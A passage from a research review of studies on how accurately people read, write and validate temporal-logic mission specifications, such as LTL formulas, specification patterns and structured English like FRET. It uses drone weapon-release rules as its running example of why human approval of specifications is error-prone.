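More experienced people do better in these studies, but training may not be the reason, since people who find logic easy may be more likely to become researchers. The embedded-systems course comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. After the lecture, reading errors fell from 48% to 39% and writing errors from 66% to 63%. The second questionnaire was harder, and its translation questions included "until", unlike those in the first, so the lecture may have helped more than these figures suggest. But the answers were anonymous and fewer students took part the second time, so individual improvement cannot be measured.

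Greenman and colleagues warned in 2022 that just telling people the correct meaning is unlikely to remove a misconception. They cited education research that favours exercises in which learners confront their own errors. Some of them then built the LTL Tutor, the online tool that Prasad and colleagues describe, to provide such exercises.

The tutor starts by generating a random formula with at most four propositions. If a learner has been leaving out "always", it makes formulas with G more likely. It then produces an English description of the formula and creates wrong options using the rewrite rules for each misconception. One example is a rule for a locomotive: if the engine is on at any moment, the headlight must be on at that moment or a later one. With e for the engine and h for the headlight, the correct formula is G(e → F h). The wrong options include:

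- e → F h, for a learner who leaves out "always"
- G(e → h), for a learner who leaves out "eventually"
- F(e → h), for a learner who uses "eventually" where "always" belongs

Random changes to the formula would make worse options. Few learners would choose G(e ∧ F h), because nothing in the English description suggests "and", and choosing it would reveal little about why they did. The tutor also discards any rewritten formula that means the same as the correct one.

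When a learner picks a wrong option, the tutor shows a trace that demonstrates why it is wrong. The tutor also continually estimates which misconceptions the learner is likely to have, giving more weight to recent errors. Once it has enough evidence of a particular misconception, it describes the false belief, explains the correct meaning and gives an example.

By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions on the tutor, and 530 of the answers (23%) were wrong. The most common misconception, a missing or imagined "always", accounted for 29% of the wrong answers. The overall rate does not measure how well people write LTL, because users only choose among formulas or traces, which is probably easier than writing a formula. Some of the tutor's English is also hard to follow, and Prasad and colleagues call phrasing such as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds"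 confusing. Because the tutor gives learners more of what they find difficult, its error rate could stay high even while they improve.

Prasad and colleagues examine whether learners improve in their 2026 talk. They model the chance of a correct answer according to who the learner is, how difficult the formula is and how many questions the learner has already answered. This can detect progress during practice, but not whether other exercises would have worked as well or whether people remember what they learned. The average user had answered only about nine questions by April 2025.

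No published study appears to have trained people in LTL and tested them again weeks or months later, so there is no basis for predicting how much a commander would remember from a course taken a year before approving a mission. None of the work described here compares trained people with a similar untrained group, either.

### Earlier experiments with Z

Researchers studied how people read formal specifications well before anyone tested how people read LTL. Much of this work used Z, a software specification notation that describes each operation by relating the state before it to the state after it. Z has no operators for "always" or "until", but its users, like users of LTL, have to reason correctly about "if", "and", "or" and "not".

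Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot reported four experiments with 120 Z users in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* (1998). The participants were university staff, students and software professionals who averaged more than four years' experience of Z. They read short specifications and chose the conclusion that followed from each.

In the experiment on "if … then", participants given specifications about realistic systems got 90% right, and those given specifications about colours and shapes got 79%. Scores ranged from 98% on the easiest type of inference to 73% on the hardest. One task described a nuclear reactor whose status is "not OK" if the coolant is too hot. A status of "not OK" tells the reader nothing definite about the coolant, because it could have another cause. On some tasks of this form, up to 45% of participants drew a conclusion anyway. An approver could make the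 same error by concluding from G(r → a), which allows a release only under authorisation, that an authorised drone will fire.

The way a rule is written also mattered. Vinter and colleagues built a statistical model from their results and applied it to a specification for a guided missile. One version had the rule "if the missile's position differs from the target's, the report is Miss", and the reader had to work out what follows from a report of Hit. The correct conclusion is that the positions match. The model predicted that an expert would reach it 96% of the time, and that a novice who saw the same rule with single letters in place of meaningful names would reach it about 61% of the time. If the rule instead said "if the report is Hit, the positions match", the predicted success rates rose to 99.5% for the expert and 97.1% for the novice.

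These are predictions for an invented example, and the model explained only 18% of the variation in the answers, but they suggest that two formulas with the same meaning can differ greatly in how often people misread them. Meaningful names are a less dependable way to prevent misreading, because in the other three experiments the group given abstract material did better on many tasks.

Vinter and colleagues report that every participant in a pilot study made the same error when translating a simple piece of Z into English. They point out that project teams could miss such shared errors in a peer review. A second approver adds little protection if both misread the formula in the same way.

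Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, were more optimistic, arguing that modest training is enough for people to understand specifications. They tested 25 students who had studied Z for about two months. The students got 89% of questions about common Z expressions right and 79% of questions about "if … then". They scored 83% when a specification contained a single "if … then", but 66% when one was nested inside another.

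Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer suggest that their results contradict those of Vinter and colleagues, but the scores for "if … then" are similar in both studies. The two groups disagree mostly about whether getting around four in five right is good enough. That may be enough for a first draft that others will test, but it is a poor standard for approving the use of a weapon.

The students did worst, at 63%, on operations whose specifications did not cover every case. In Z, a value that the specification does not mention may change, whereas in most programs it stays the same. Greenman and colleagues found that some students made the same assumption in LTL, expecting lights and locomotive parts to stay as they were unless the formula specified a change. An author who assumes this could specify that a drone's weapon is safe at take-off and wrongly believe that the formula also requires it to stay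 safe afterwards.

### Other recent evidence

Studies from 2025 and 2026 describe the kinds of errors more than their frequency. Killich and colleagues collected 7,210 pairs of wrong and correct formulas in computation tree logic from courses in those two years. The most common repair was adding a missing "always", but this alone fixed only 3% of the pairs. The collection contains no correct first attempts, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

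*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports a controlled experiment outside temporal logic that examined confidence as well as accuracy. Its 86 participants judged formal statements of what a piece of code guarantees after it has run. Some of the statements were wrong, and some came with misleading comments in English. The participants judged such statements poorly and were too sure of their judgements. If people who approve mission specifications are similar, they may not ask for help when they need it.

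### How far the rates apply to missions

The LTL figures come from conditions quite unlike mission planning, and some of the differences could make the error rates too high for commanders while others could make them too low. Greenman and colleagues chose the questions that had exposed the most misconceptions in the first round, so a typical set of orders might cause fewer errors. The students received credit for taking part even if their answers were wrong, so some may not have tried very hard.

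The tests were also easier than real work because their formulas were short and used at most three propositions. A mission specification has many more propositions, and its formulas interact. In both studies, Greenman and colleagues suspected that more complicated formulas would reveal further problems.

The participants also worked without tools that could show them what a formula allows. Such tools might have caught many of their errors, but not all. If an author builds the same mistake into both the formula and the model of the system, checking one against the other won't reveal it.

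None of the LTL studies reports testing military officers. The student participants came from a few courses at two or three universities, and nearly everyone tested had a technical background. A commander new to LTL would probably perform at first more like the embedded-systems students than the symposium respondents, and might do worse than either group. Commanders may have advantages that these tests did not measure, such as knowing the mission well enough to notice an odd result.

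The rates also apply to single formulas, but a mission needs all of its formulas to be right. If an author got each formula wrong 28% of the time, as the researchers did, and the errors were independent, a five-formula specification would be entirely correct only about one time in five. Errors are probably not independent, because a person who understands the operators will tend to get most formulas right and a person with a misconception will repeat it. Fully correct specifications would then be more common than one in five, but the errors would be concentrated in the work of particular authors.

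## Whether people can tell a safe specification from an unsafe one

An approver who reads a formula correctly can still miss behaviour it permits. In two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the US Department of Defense, people did badly at judging whether a specification was safe.

### Why validation is harder than reading

Unlike trace matching, validation concerns every course of events that a formula allows, and the approver has to find the bad ones unaided.

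A small grid shows the difference. Suppose a drone starts in the bottom-left square of a three-by-three grid, at x = 1 and y = 1. At each step it moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. The order is to reach the top-right square within four moves without entering the no-strike zone, the centre square. Four moves is the minimum, so every route that arrives in time has two moves up and two moves right. Four of the six such routes cross the centre, and the other two follow the edges.

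Each specification below starts with F[0,4] (x = 3 ∧ y = 3), which requires the drone to reach the top-right square by time 4, and then adds another condition.

| Added condition | Routes allowed | Routes through the zone | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| F[0,4] (x = 1 ∧ y = 3) | 1 | 0 | Valid |
| F[0,4] (x = 1 ∧ y = 2) | 3 | 2 | Invalid, because it allows a violation |
| F[0,4] (x = 1 ∧ y = 3) ∧ F[0,4] (x = 3 ∧ y = 1) | 0 | 0 | Invalid, because no route satisfies it |

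An author would normally forbid the centre square directly, with G[0,4] ¬(x = 2 ∧ y = 2). But software that infers specifications from recorded behaviour can produce indirect formulas like those in the table, and their safety depends on the map as much as on the wording.

The specification in the middle row is the dangerous one. An approver who tries the route up, up, right, right will see the drone arrive safely and may approve the specification. But the formula also allows routes such as up, right, right, up, which crosses the zone. One unsafe route is enough to reject a specification, but approving it requires knowing that every route the formula allows is safe. On this grid, an approver could check all three routes. A drone with five choices at each of 30 steps has about 10²¹ possible sequences of moves, too many to check, so the approver has to reason from the formula.

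### The capture-the-flag experiment

In their 2023 experiment, Siu and colleagues gave 62 adults a similar problem as a game. They recruited volunteers from the general public and emailed formal-methods research groups to find experts. Participants first learned the rules and notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60.

Each case showed a grid with the starting positions of the blue team, and sometimes of red opponents who never moved. Below it was an STL specification for blue's movements. To win, blue had to avoid red, reach a flag and bring it home. Participants chose one of three answers:

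- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plans that satisfy it lose the game.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would have scored about 33%. Half the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the average participant, while approving every unsafe specification.

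Participants who rejected an invalid specification for the wrong reason got no credit, although an approver who did the same would still have stopped the mission. Participants would therefore probably have turned down a larger share of the invalid specifications than they classified correctly.

Siu and colleagues presented each specification as a raw formula, as indented English with the symbols translated into words and each condition on its own line, or as a decision tree, a chart that branches on one condition at a time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, although participants preferred the English version and several praised its resemblance to ordinary language. Unfamiliar symbols therefore cannot fully explain the low scores.

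Errors rose slightly, but not significantly, as specifications became longer and more deeply nested. The specifications covered a narrow range of lengths, from 17 to 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rule sets were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

### Affirmation bias and overconfidence

Participants tended to judge specifications valid whether or not they were, which Siu and colleagues call an affirmation bias. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications (Cohen's d = 0.82), but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose (d = −1.12). Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually call a magnitude above 0.8 large.

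The evidence for a bias is that the same people were mostly right when the correct answer was "valid" and mostly wrong when the specification was unsafe. The second figure would mean little on its own, because someone guessing among three answers would also get the unsafe specifications wrong more often than right.

Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An approver who did this would accept the middle specification in the grid example. Siu and colleagues also cite older psychological research showing that people take longer to process negative statements than positive ones.

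To see whether the pattern appeared elsewhere, they reanalysed the trace-matching answers that Greenman and colleagues had collected. Those participants did much better overall. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every case except the one involving traces that violated the formula. This is weaker support, since a difference can miss statistical significance just because a group is small.

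Accuracy rose with participants' familiarity with formal methods, but the correlation was modest (0.28, where 1 is a perfect relationship), and scores varied widely even among the 13 people who rated themselves familiar. These 13 did not differ significantly from the other participants in how often they chose each of the three answers, so there is no sign that expertise made people more likely to reject a specification.

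Participants' confidence was almost useless as a guide to their accuracy. Overall, they were only very slightly more confident in right answers than in wrong ones (d = 0.09). The 13 who were familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so a commander may learn very little by asking a specialist how sure they are.

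### Making people construct examples

If approvers stop at the first good plan, forcing them to explore further might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu, tested this idea at the same laboratory in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024). They borrowed it from active learning, in which students work through tasks instead of only reading or listening. A 2014 analysis of 225 studies found that active learning improved results in science and engineering courses.

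In this simpler game, a single blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of any red player. The red players stood still. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. The specifications used English words for "always" and "eventually" and left out "until", but they gave positions as coordinates. Hurley and colleagues used coordinates because a rule such as "always stay more than two squares from the enemy" would have made the answer obvious.

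A control group judged whether each specification was valid without drawing routes. A second group first had to draw routes that satisfied the specification, either three winning routes to call it valid or one losing route to call it invalid. A third group had the same task, but software checked each route and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Group | Correct answers (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
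|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no checking | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with checking | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%. Every group did better than the 50% expected from guessing, and accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. Drawing routes took people about twice as long. Hurley and colleagues considered scores of 60% to 70% unacceptable for most operational uses.

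The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Excluding participants who gave up, the control group had 13 people and the group with checking had 15. Scores varied so much that the true effect of drawing checked routes could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 16. Weak evidence also suggested that drawing routes helped people with less scientific training, but the control group had too few such people to test this.

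The routes participants drew partly explain why the exercise did not help more. When nobody checked the routes, 34% broke the specification, sometimes by a single step and sometimes because the participant had ignored part of it. Some participants understood the constraints well enough to follow them but still answered wrongly. On invalid specifications, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with routes that satisfied the specification. These participants had drawn winning routes and concluded that all routes would win. Hurley and colleagues think that drawing routes may have focused people's attention on a small part of what the specification allowed.

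One participant took the opposite approach: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If such a robot could not get tagged, the participant only had to check whether it would reach the goal in time. This is a sound way to validate a prohibition, because it starts with the worst behaviour the formula might permit. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software find them, but tested neither.

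### Why 45% and 65% cannot be compared

Participants beat guessing by a similar margin in both experiments, about 12 percentage points in the first and 15 in the second. The higher average in the second experiment shouldn't be read as progress, because guessing would have scored 50% there, with two possible answers, and only 33% in the first, with three.

The 2024 specifications were also longer, at 43 to 97 symbols, but the game had one player and no flag to carry home. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up, and they counted an answer as wrong if a participant in the group with checking stopped drawing routes and guessed. Some of these differences raise the score and others lower it, and nobody has tested the same people on both versions.

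The 2024 experiment did not reproduce the affirmation bias. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. One possible reason is that two of the three groups had to draw three routes before approving a specification but only one before rejecting it, which made approval more work, but this would not explain the control group's results. The experiment was more consistent with the earlier finding about confidence, since no group was significantly more confident when its answers were right.

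The bias is plausible but not settled, because the evidence for it comes mainly from one experiment with 62 people. The low accuracy is better supported, although both results come from the same laboratory and concern small grid games.

### Are formal specifications interpretable?

These results conflict with a common argument for using temporal logic in robotics. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) argues that formal methods could provide interpretability and behavioural guarantees for robots controlled by neural networks, and could turn opaque models into transparent ones. Every symbol in a formula has a definite meaning, and the whole formula may fit on a few lines, whereas a neural network's behaviour depends on a huge number of values, most of which mean nothing individually.

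People can also inspect and remove parts of a formula. Craven, Oden and colleagues (2019), in *Man-Machine Interoperation in Training for Large Force Exercise Air Missions*, used software to learn LTL formulas from the scores an expert gave to simulated air missions. The formula for air superiority required the strike aircraft to release their weapons but not to hit the correct target. Another required all enemy aircraft to be destroyed before the end of the period set for the strike, which the researchers thought unnecessary. They argued that such extra requirements were transparent in the model, because anyone could find the clause and delete it.

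This is evidence that people can find faults by reading formulas. If a planner had used the air-superiority formula as a mission specification, a plan that bombed the wrong target could have satisfied it. But the readers had designed the system, including its propositions and the three templates from which it built every formula. They were also listing what each formula contained, which is easier than working out everything it allows. Nobody measured how many faults they missed.

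Siu and colleagues looked for evidence from other readers in a database of academic papers from 2012 to 2022. They searched for work on temporal logic that used words such as "interpretable" or "transparent", and found 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three cited social-science research to support the claim, but none used that research in its method. None of the 25 tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. The search covered one database and one set of terms, so it could have missed exceptions.

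There has been at least one test since. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning, 2024) compares ordinary formulas with a hierarchical version that splits a long formula into levels. The 25 participants, who had a background in science or engineering, answered questions faster and more accurately with the hierarchical version. The researchers then dropped the participants who had answered too many questions wrongly and counted which version the remaining 20 preferred. That is reasonable for comparing two notations among people who can read both, but the count leaves out the people for whom neither notation worked.

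According to MIT News, Siu responds to the argument for interpretability by saying that researchers have confused precise meaning with meaning that people can grasp. He and his co-authors want the field to stop claiming that formal specifications are inherently interpretable until there is evidence. They think even the narrower assumption that trained people can use them for validation is poorly supported. Hurley and colleagues compare claiming interpretability without evidence to calling a learning method "accurate" without giving an accuracy figure. None of them recommends abandoning formal specifications, and Siu wants more work on how to present them and how people use them.

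The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Neither experiment compared formulas with neural networks or computer code, so formulas may well be easier to understand than those alternatives. Hurley and colleagues also acknowledge that validation sets a particularly high standard, because it requires a person to predict all the consequences of a specification. That is still the relevant standard for somebody who approves the use of weapons. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) treats as a central problem the difficulty that people without expertise in formal methods have in judging whether a formula matches its intended meaning.

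### Would officers do better?

No published study appears to have tested serving military personnel on reading, writing or validating temporal logic. The US defence department funded both Lincoln Laboratory experiments, and MIT News describes the 2023 experiment as part of a project on robots and their operators, "especially those in the military". But the participants were mostly volunteers from the general public, and neither paper reports recruiting service members.

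The expert in the study by Craven and colleagues comes closest. He was an F-22 pilot who had served several times as a mission commander at Red Flag, a large US Air Force exercise. He scored 24 simulated missions, each with 18 friendly aircraft, and the software learned its formulas from his scores. The researchers, not the pilot, then interpreted the formulas.

Singh, Miller and Reid (2021), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, worked with 24 people whose backgrounds included defence science and government. Participants saw a drone team's surveillance plans drawn on a map, along with new intelligence that the planning software could not take into account, such as fog over part of the area. They wrote instructions in plain English to improve the plans, and the researchers translated these into LTL. The new plans scored about 10% better on average, and the instructions failed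 to improve the plan in only nine of 144 cases.

These participants could evidently recognise a bad plan and say how to fix it. They never had to find a fault in a formula, and they did not see the plans that resulted from their instructions. In one task, involving a friendly vessel and a hostile one armed with missiles, the resulting plans scored worse than those the participants had drawn by hand. Singh and colleagues report that the constraints had not controlled the drones as intended, and believe the participants would have corrected the constraints if they had seen the plans.

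Officers would differ from the Lincoln Laboratory volunteers in several ways, not all of them to the officers' advantage. Most of the volunteers were new to formal logic, and all learned the task and took the test in one session. The benefits of active learning usually appear over a semester or more, so a longer course might work where a single session did not. Siu and colleagues point out that even experts in formal methods rarely practise checking specifications by hand. They suggest borrowing from the training of auditors and lawyers, whose work includes finding ways people could break rules. Military planners who routinely consider how an enemy might defeat a plan may have a similar habit, but nobody has tested whether it helps them check formulas.

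Officers know their missions and could use propositions such as "inside the no-strike zone" instead of raw coordinates, which should make validation easier. But the games had static opponents and a simple definition of winning, whereas real opponents move and a commander's intentions are harder to define. Hurley and colleagues needed the simple definition to mark the answers, and they concede that software could have checked it.

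The stakes were also low. Participants in the 2023 experiment could earn at most $50, and those in 2024 at most $35, with no penalty for mistakes. Officers who would be held responsible for a wrongful strike have much stronger reasons to be careful, although they may also have less time.

Unsafe specifications would probably be rarer in practice than in the 2023 experiment, where half were invalid. If one specification in ten were unsafe and an approver caught half of the unsafe ones, five unsafe specifications out of every 100 reviewed would be approved. Having fewer unsafe specifications is good for the mission, but it may make approvers less vigilant, because after a long run of sound specifications they may come to expect the next one to be sound too. Siu and colleagues say it is still unknown how such expectations would interact with the affirmation bias.

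## Structured English, patterns and diagrams in place of formulas

The error rates described so far may come from the notation rather than the people using it. LTL's operators are single letters, leaving one out can change the whole meaning, and the English words they stand for are misleading. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, call it "unrealistic and highly error-prone" to expect developers to write requirements directly in logic. They work on FRET, a NASA tool that is one of the alternatives.

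With these alternatives, the person writing the specification picks a ready-made pattern, writes a sentence in restricted English or draws a diagram, and software supplies the formula. In the 2023 Lincoln Laboratory experiment, indented English and decision trees did not make people significantly better at spotting unsafe specifications, which counts against this approach. But those formats only translated each formula piece by piece. A pattern could do better because it supplies a whole formula that somebody has already checked.

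### Specification patterns

A specification pattern is a ready-made formula for a common requirement, with blanks to fill in. Matthew Dwyer and colleagues published the best-known catalogue in the late 1990s. Its occurrence patterns include "r never occurs" and "r occurs at most n times", and its order patterns include "a precedes r" and "c leads to r". Each pattern has a scope, such as the whole mission, the time before an event, or the time after one event until another.

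The standing order "No release until authorised" fits the precedence pattern. The author fills in "a precedes r" and takes (¬r) W a from the catalogue, without having to choose between U and W. Scopes help with harder orders. If v means that headquarters withdraws its authorisation, the entry "after v until a, r never occurs" becomes G((v ∧ ¬a) → ((¬r) W a)). This is equivalent to the withdrawal rule given earlier, which is awkward to write from scratch.

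However, the pattern does not prompt anyone to consider that an authorisation may be withdrawn. On its own, "a precedes r" allows a release after the authorisation has lapsed.

*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) presents a similar catalogue for robots. Its 22 patterns cover movement, avoidance and reactions to events, and were derived from 245 mission requirements in robotics papers published between 2013 and 2017. The future avoidance pattern is G(c → G ¬l), where l is a location. Replacing l with r gives G(c → G ¬r), the correct formula for "Once civilians are seen, never release again". This includes the second G ("always"), which people writing specifications tend to leave out.

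Some of the pattern names need as much care as the operators. The catalogue has three patterns for visiting waypoints one after another. "Sequenced visit", the shorter formula of Humphrey and her co-authors, allows early visits. "Ordered visit" forbids them, and "strict ordered visit" also forbids returning to one waypoint before reaching the next. In everyday English, "in sequence" and "in order" mean the same thing. An author who browses the catalogue sees the three patterns side by side with example traces and realises there is a choice to make, but an approver who sees only the words "sequenced visit" may not know there were alternatives.

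The catalogue's template for past avoidance, (¬l) U p, also does not match its English example, which says that if the robot enters location 1, it should not have visited location 2 before. A robot that stays away from both locations obeys the English but violates the formula, because U requires the robot to enter location 1 at some point. *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) contains the same mismatch. It presents a formula with U as the correct translation of a rule that one activity must not happen "unless" another has already happened.

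These specialists, writing about how to make specifications easier to get right, made the same mistake as half of the 57 US students. For a drone, the past avoidance pattern would turn "Stay out of the zone until authorised" into a requirement that authorisation arrive. An error in a shared template affects everyone who uses it, though it also needs correcting only once.

Even with perfect templates, somebody has to choose the right one. Menghi and colleagues tested this on 436 requirements, nearly all taken from files that robot developers had written. Two members of the team independently chose patterns for each requirement. They could not express 66, and at least one of them found another 102 ambiguous. Both considered the remaining 268 clear, but they chose the same patterns for only 112 of these and different patterns for 156.

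Two people who had helped to build the catalogue chose different patterns more often than the same ones for sentences that neither thought ambiguous. The team counts this in favour of the catalogue, because each choice of patterns has a precise meaning that the English lacked. That is an advantage, and some of the differing choices may have meant the same thing. But a staff officer who turns an order into patterns would face the same problem with less practice.

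### How patterns compare with formulas in experiments

Two sets of experiments at the University of Vienna give the best evidence that notation matters. One set, reported in *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020), tested how well people understood existing specifications. Czepa and Zdun randomly assigned 216 participants across two experiments to LTL, Dwyer's patterns or an event-processing language, in which the writer lists the sequences of events that satisfy or break a rule. In both experiments, participants understood the patterns best and LTL worst.

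Czepa and colleagues then tested how well 215 computer science students could write specifications. Each student had a week to study a short introduction to one of the three notations. They then had up to 90 minutes to formalise five rules about bank loans, stomach surgery and building work involving lead paint, and could use their notes. Three experts marked every answer independently and discussed any large differences. The table shows the average mark for capturing the meaning of the rules.

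| Participants | LTL | Event-processing language | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Master's students | 31% | 50% | 47% |
| Students from either group with at least a year's work in industry | 31% | 44% | 49% |

Patterns raised the average mark by 22 percentage points for bachelor's students and 16 for master's students, far more than the embedded-systems students in the 2024 study gained from a lecture. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the pattern group was more able. The comparison among master's students is less certain because only 17 of them used patterns. The LTL marks may also be slightly too high, because the experts' own example uses U where the rule needs W, and they may have accepted the same error from students.

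Still, the pattern groups earned only about half the available marks. These averages include partial credit, so they do not show how many rules the students got completely right. The rules were longer than those in most LTL studies, and the students had only a week of private study, so experienced users would probably do better.

The students' confidence differed little between notations. Among bachelor's students, those using patterns rated their answers as correct 37% of the time, compared with 35% for those using LTL, although the LTL group's marks were much lower. However, the LTL group rated its answers as wrong more often (37% compared with 22%), so its members had some sense of their difficulties.

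### Structured English: FRET and LTLMoP

Structured English goes further than patterns by letting the author write what looks like an ordinary sentence. The best-documented example is FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, which NASA's Ames Research Center developed with other research teams. As users type a sentence in its language, FRETish, the software colours each part, then displays an explanation, a diagram and the formula.

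A FRETish sentence for the drone might read "in transit_mode whenever civilians the drone shall immediately satisfy !release", where the exclamation mark means "not". It has these fields:

- Scope ("in transit_mode"): the part of the mission in which the rule applies. If the author leaves this out, the rule covers the whole mission.
- Condition ("whenever civilians"): what brings the rule into play.
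- Component ("the drone"): the thing that must obey, followed by the fixed word "shall".
- Timing ("immediately"): when the response must hold, counted from the condition.
- Response ("satisfy !release"): what must be true.

Only the component, "shall" and the response are required. If the writer leaves out the scope, the example becomes G(c → ¬r), which forbids any release while civilians are in view. A recent extension adds a field for probabilities.

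The software builds each formula from the choice of scope, condition and timing. Mavridou and colleagues extended FRETish from 160 combinations to 560. To check the new formulas, they generated random models and compared each formula's result with the result that the sentence's meaning requires. The checks found errors that the team had missed despite its experience with logic. In one, the team had confused a rule that applies even if a mode never ends with a rule that applies only if the mode ends.

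LTLMoP is an earlier system of this kind for robots, from around 2010. The user draws a map of named regions, lists the robot's sensors and actions, and writes instructions in structured English. The software translates these into LTL and synthesises a controller. FRET's output mostly goes to tools that check or monitor a system somebody else has built, so a wrong sentence may conflict with the design. LTLMoP generates the robot's behaviour directly from the sentences, so there is no separate design for a wrong one to conflict with. The same would be true of a drone whose mission comes from synthesis.

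*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes applying FRET to real designs, including an aircraft engine controller, a lung ventilator, an inspection rover and a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) applies it to a robot that helps people to dress. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) reports that an industrial partner on the engine controller found the FRETish sentences "much more clear" than the original English. The partner also valued having to think about what each requirement meant.

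These experience reports show that trained engineers can write useful requirements in FRETish and like doing so, but none of them measured whether newcomers read the sentences correctly. In the case study by Mavridou and colleagues, the research arm of the aerospace company RTX supplied 21 requirements for an aircraft that taxis, takes off and lands by itself. Although the RTX team already knew formal logic, the two sides spent about 30 hours over several months confirming that the formal versions meant the same as the originals, or nearly an hour and a half per requirement.

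### Familiar words with unexpected meanings

A sentence in structured English has exactly one formal meaning, but the reader may expect a different one. A commander could misunderstand two features of FRETish. "If", "when" and "upon" all mean "at the moment the condition becomes true", and only "whenever" covers every moment at which it is true. If the writer leaves out the timing, the software uses "eventually" by default.

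The table applies the translation rules that Mavridou and colleagues give to four similar sentences about the drone.

| FRETish sentence | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| whenever civilians the drone shall immediately satisfy !release | G(c → ¬r) | No release while civilians are in view |
| if civilians the drone shall immediately satisfy !release | (c → ¬r) ∧ G((¬c ∧ X c) → X ¬r) | No release at the moment civilians come into view |
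| if civilians the drone shall always satisfy !release | G(c → G ¬r) | No release ever again once civilians have been in view |
| if civilians the drone shall satisfy !release | (c → F ¬r) ∧ G((¬c ∧ X c) → X F ¬r) | At least one moment without a release after civilians come into view |

The second and fourth allow an attack while civilians are in view, though many people would read all four as forbidding it. The second allows the trace { } {c} {c, r} { }, in which the drone waits one moment and then fires with the civilians still there. The fourth allows the drone to fire as soon as it sees civilians and for as long as its weapons last, provided that it eventually stops. The writer left out an optional word and so in effect wrote "eventually" instead of "always", which is one of the most dangerous errors in LTL.

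An author who studies FRET's explanations and diagrams might notice the problem, but an approver who receives a printed list of sentences may not have the explanations. The partner at RTX said that the explanations, diagrams and simulator helped, and thought that FRET takes only a short time to learn, but warned that conditions and modes require understanding "beyond the immediate natural intuition of a novice user". *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* likewise counts it as a drawback of structured English that users must know the template language, its underlying assumptions and its boundary cases.

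In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues measured how often such sentences mislead people. They studied HanforPL, a pattern-based structured English that carmakers use to write requirements. The 36 people in the analysis were mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers. Each saw 17 sentences with four timing diagrams per sentence, and judged whether the behaviour in each diagram satisfied the sentence. A timing diagram draws each proposition as a line that steps up and down to show when the proposition is true.

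The 26 participants with no training in HanforPL got 75% of the 68 answers right, and the ten with some training got 79%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Guessing would have scored 50%. Simple sentences caused almost no errors. For example, people were right 99% of the time about "it is always the case that R holds". The table shows some of the phrases that caused the most errors.

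| Phrase | Formal meaning that people missed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| "once R becomes satisfied" | R must change from false to true, so being true at the start does not count | 11–17% |
| "then T holds afterwards" | T must hold straight away, not just at some later time | 42–53% |
| "if R holds, then S holds after at most …" | S may hold at the same time as R | 47–58% |
| "if R holds, then S holds as well" | S may also hold when R does not | 64% |

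A score of 11–17% on a yes-or-no question is much worse than guessing, so the participants must have shared a wrong expectation. When R was true from the left edge of the diagram, they assumed it had been false before the diagram began and had just changed. Training in logic helped with most of the test but made little difference here, as participants who had it got at most 20% of these answers right.

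Suppose a rule says that once civilians become visible, the drone must hold fire for at least 60 seconds. If civilians are visible when the mission starts, the rule does not apply in HanforPL, and the drone may fire. Nearly everyone in the study would have expected it to apply. It does apply in FRETish, which treats a condition that is true at the start as having just become true. Someone who had learned one of these languages could therefore misread the other.

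The meaning of "until" varies in the same way. In FRETish, "the drone shall until authorised satisfy !release" means (¬r) W a, which does not require authorisation ever to come. The robotic patterns of Menghi and colleagues use the strong version for waiting, which does require the awaited event to happen. A phrase can also have two meanings within one language. When HanforPL's designers extended it, they accidentally gave "holds after at most" one meaning in conditional sentences and another elsewhere. In conditional sentences the response has to hold only for a while, but elsewhere it has to hold from then on. About 90% of answers were right for the conditional version and 53% for the other.

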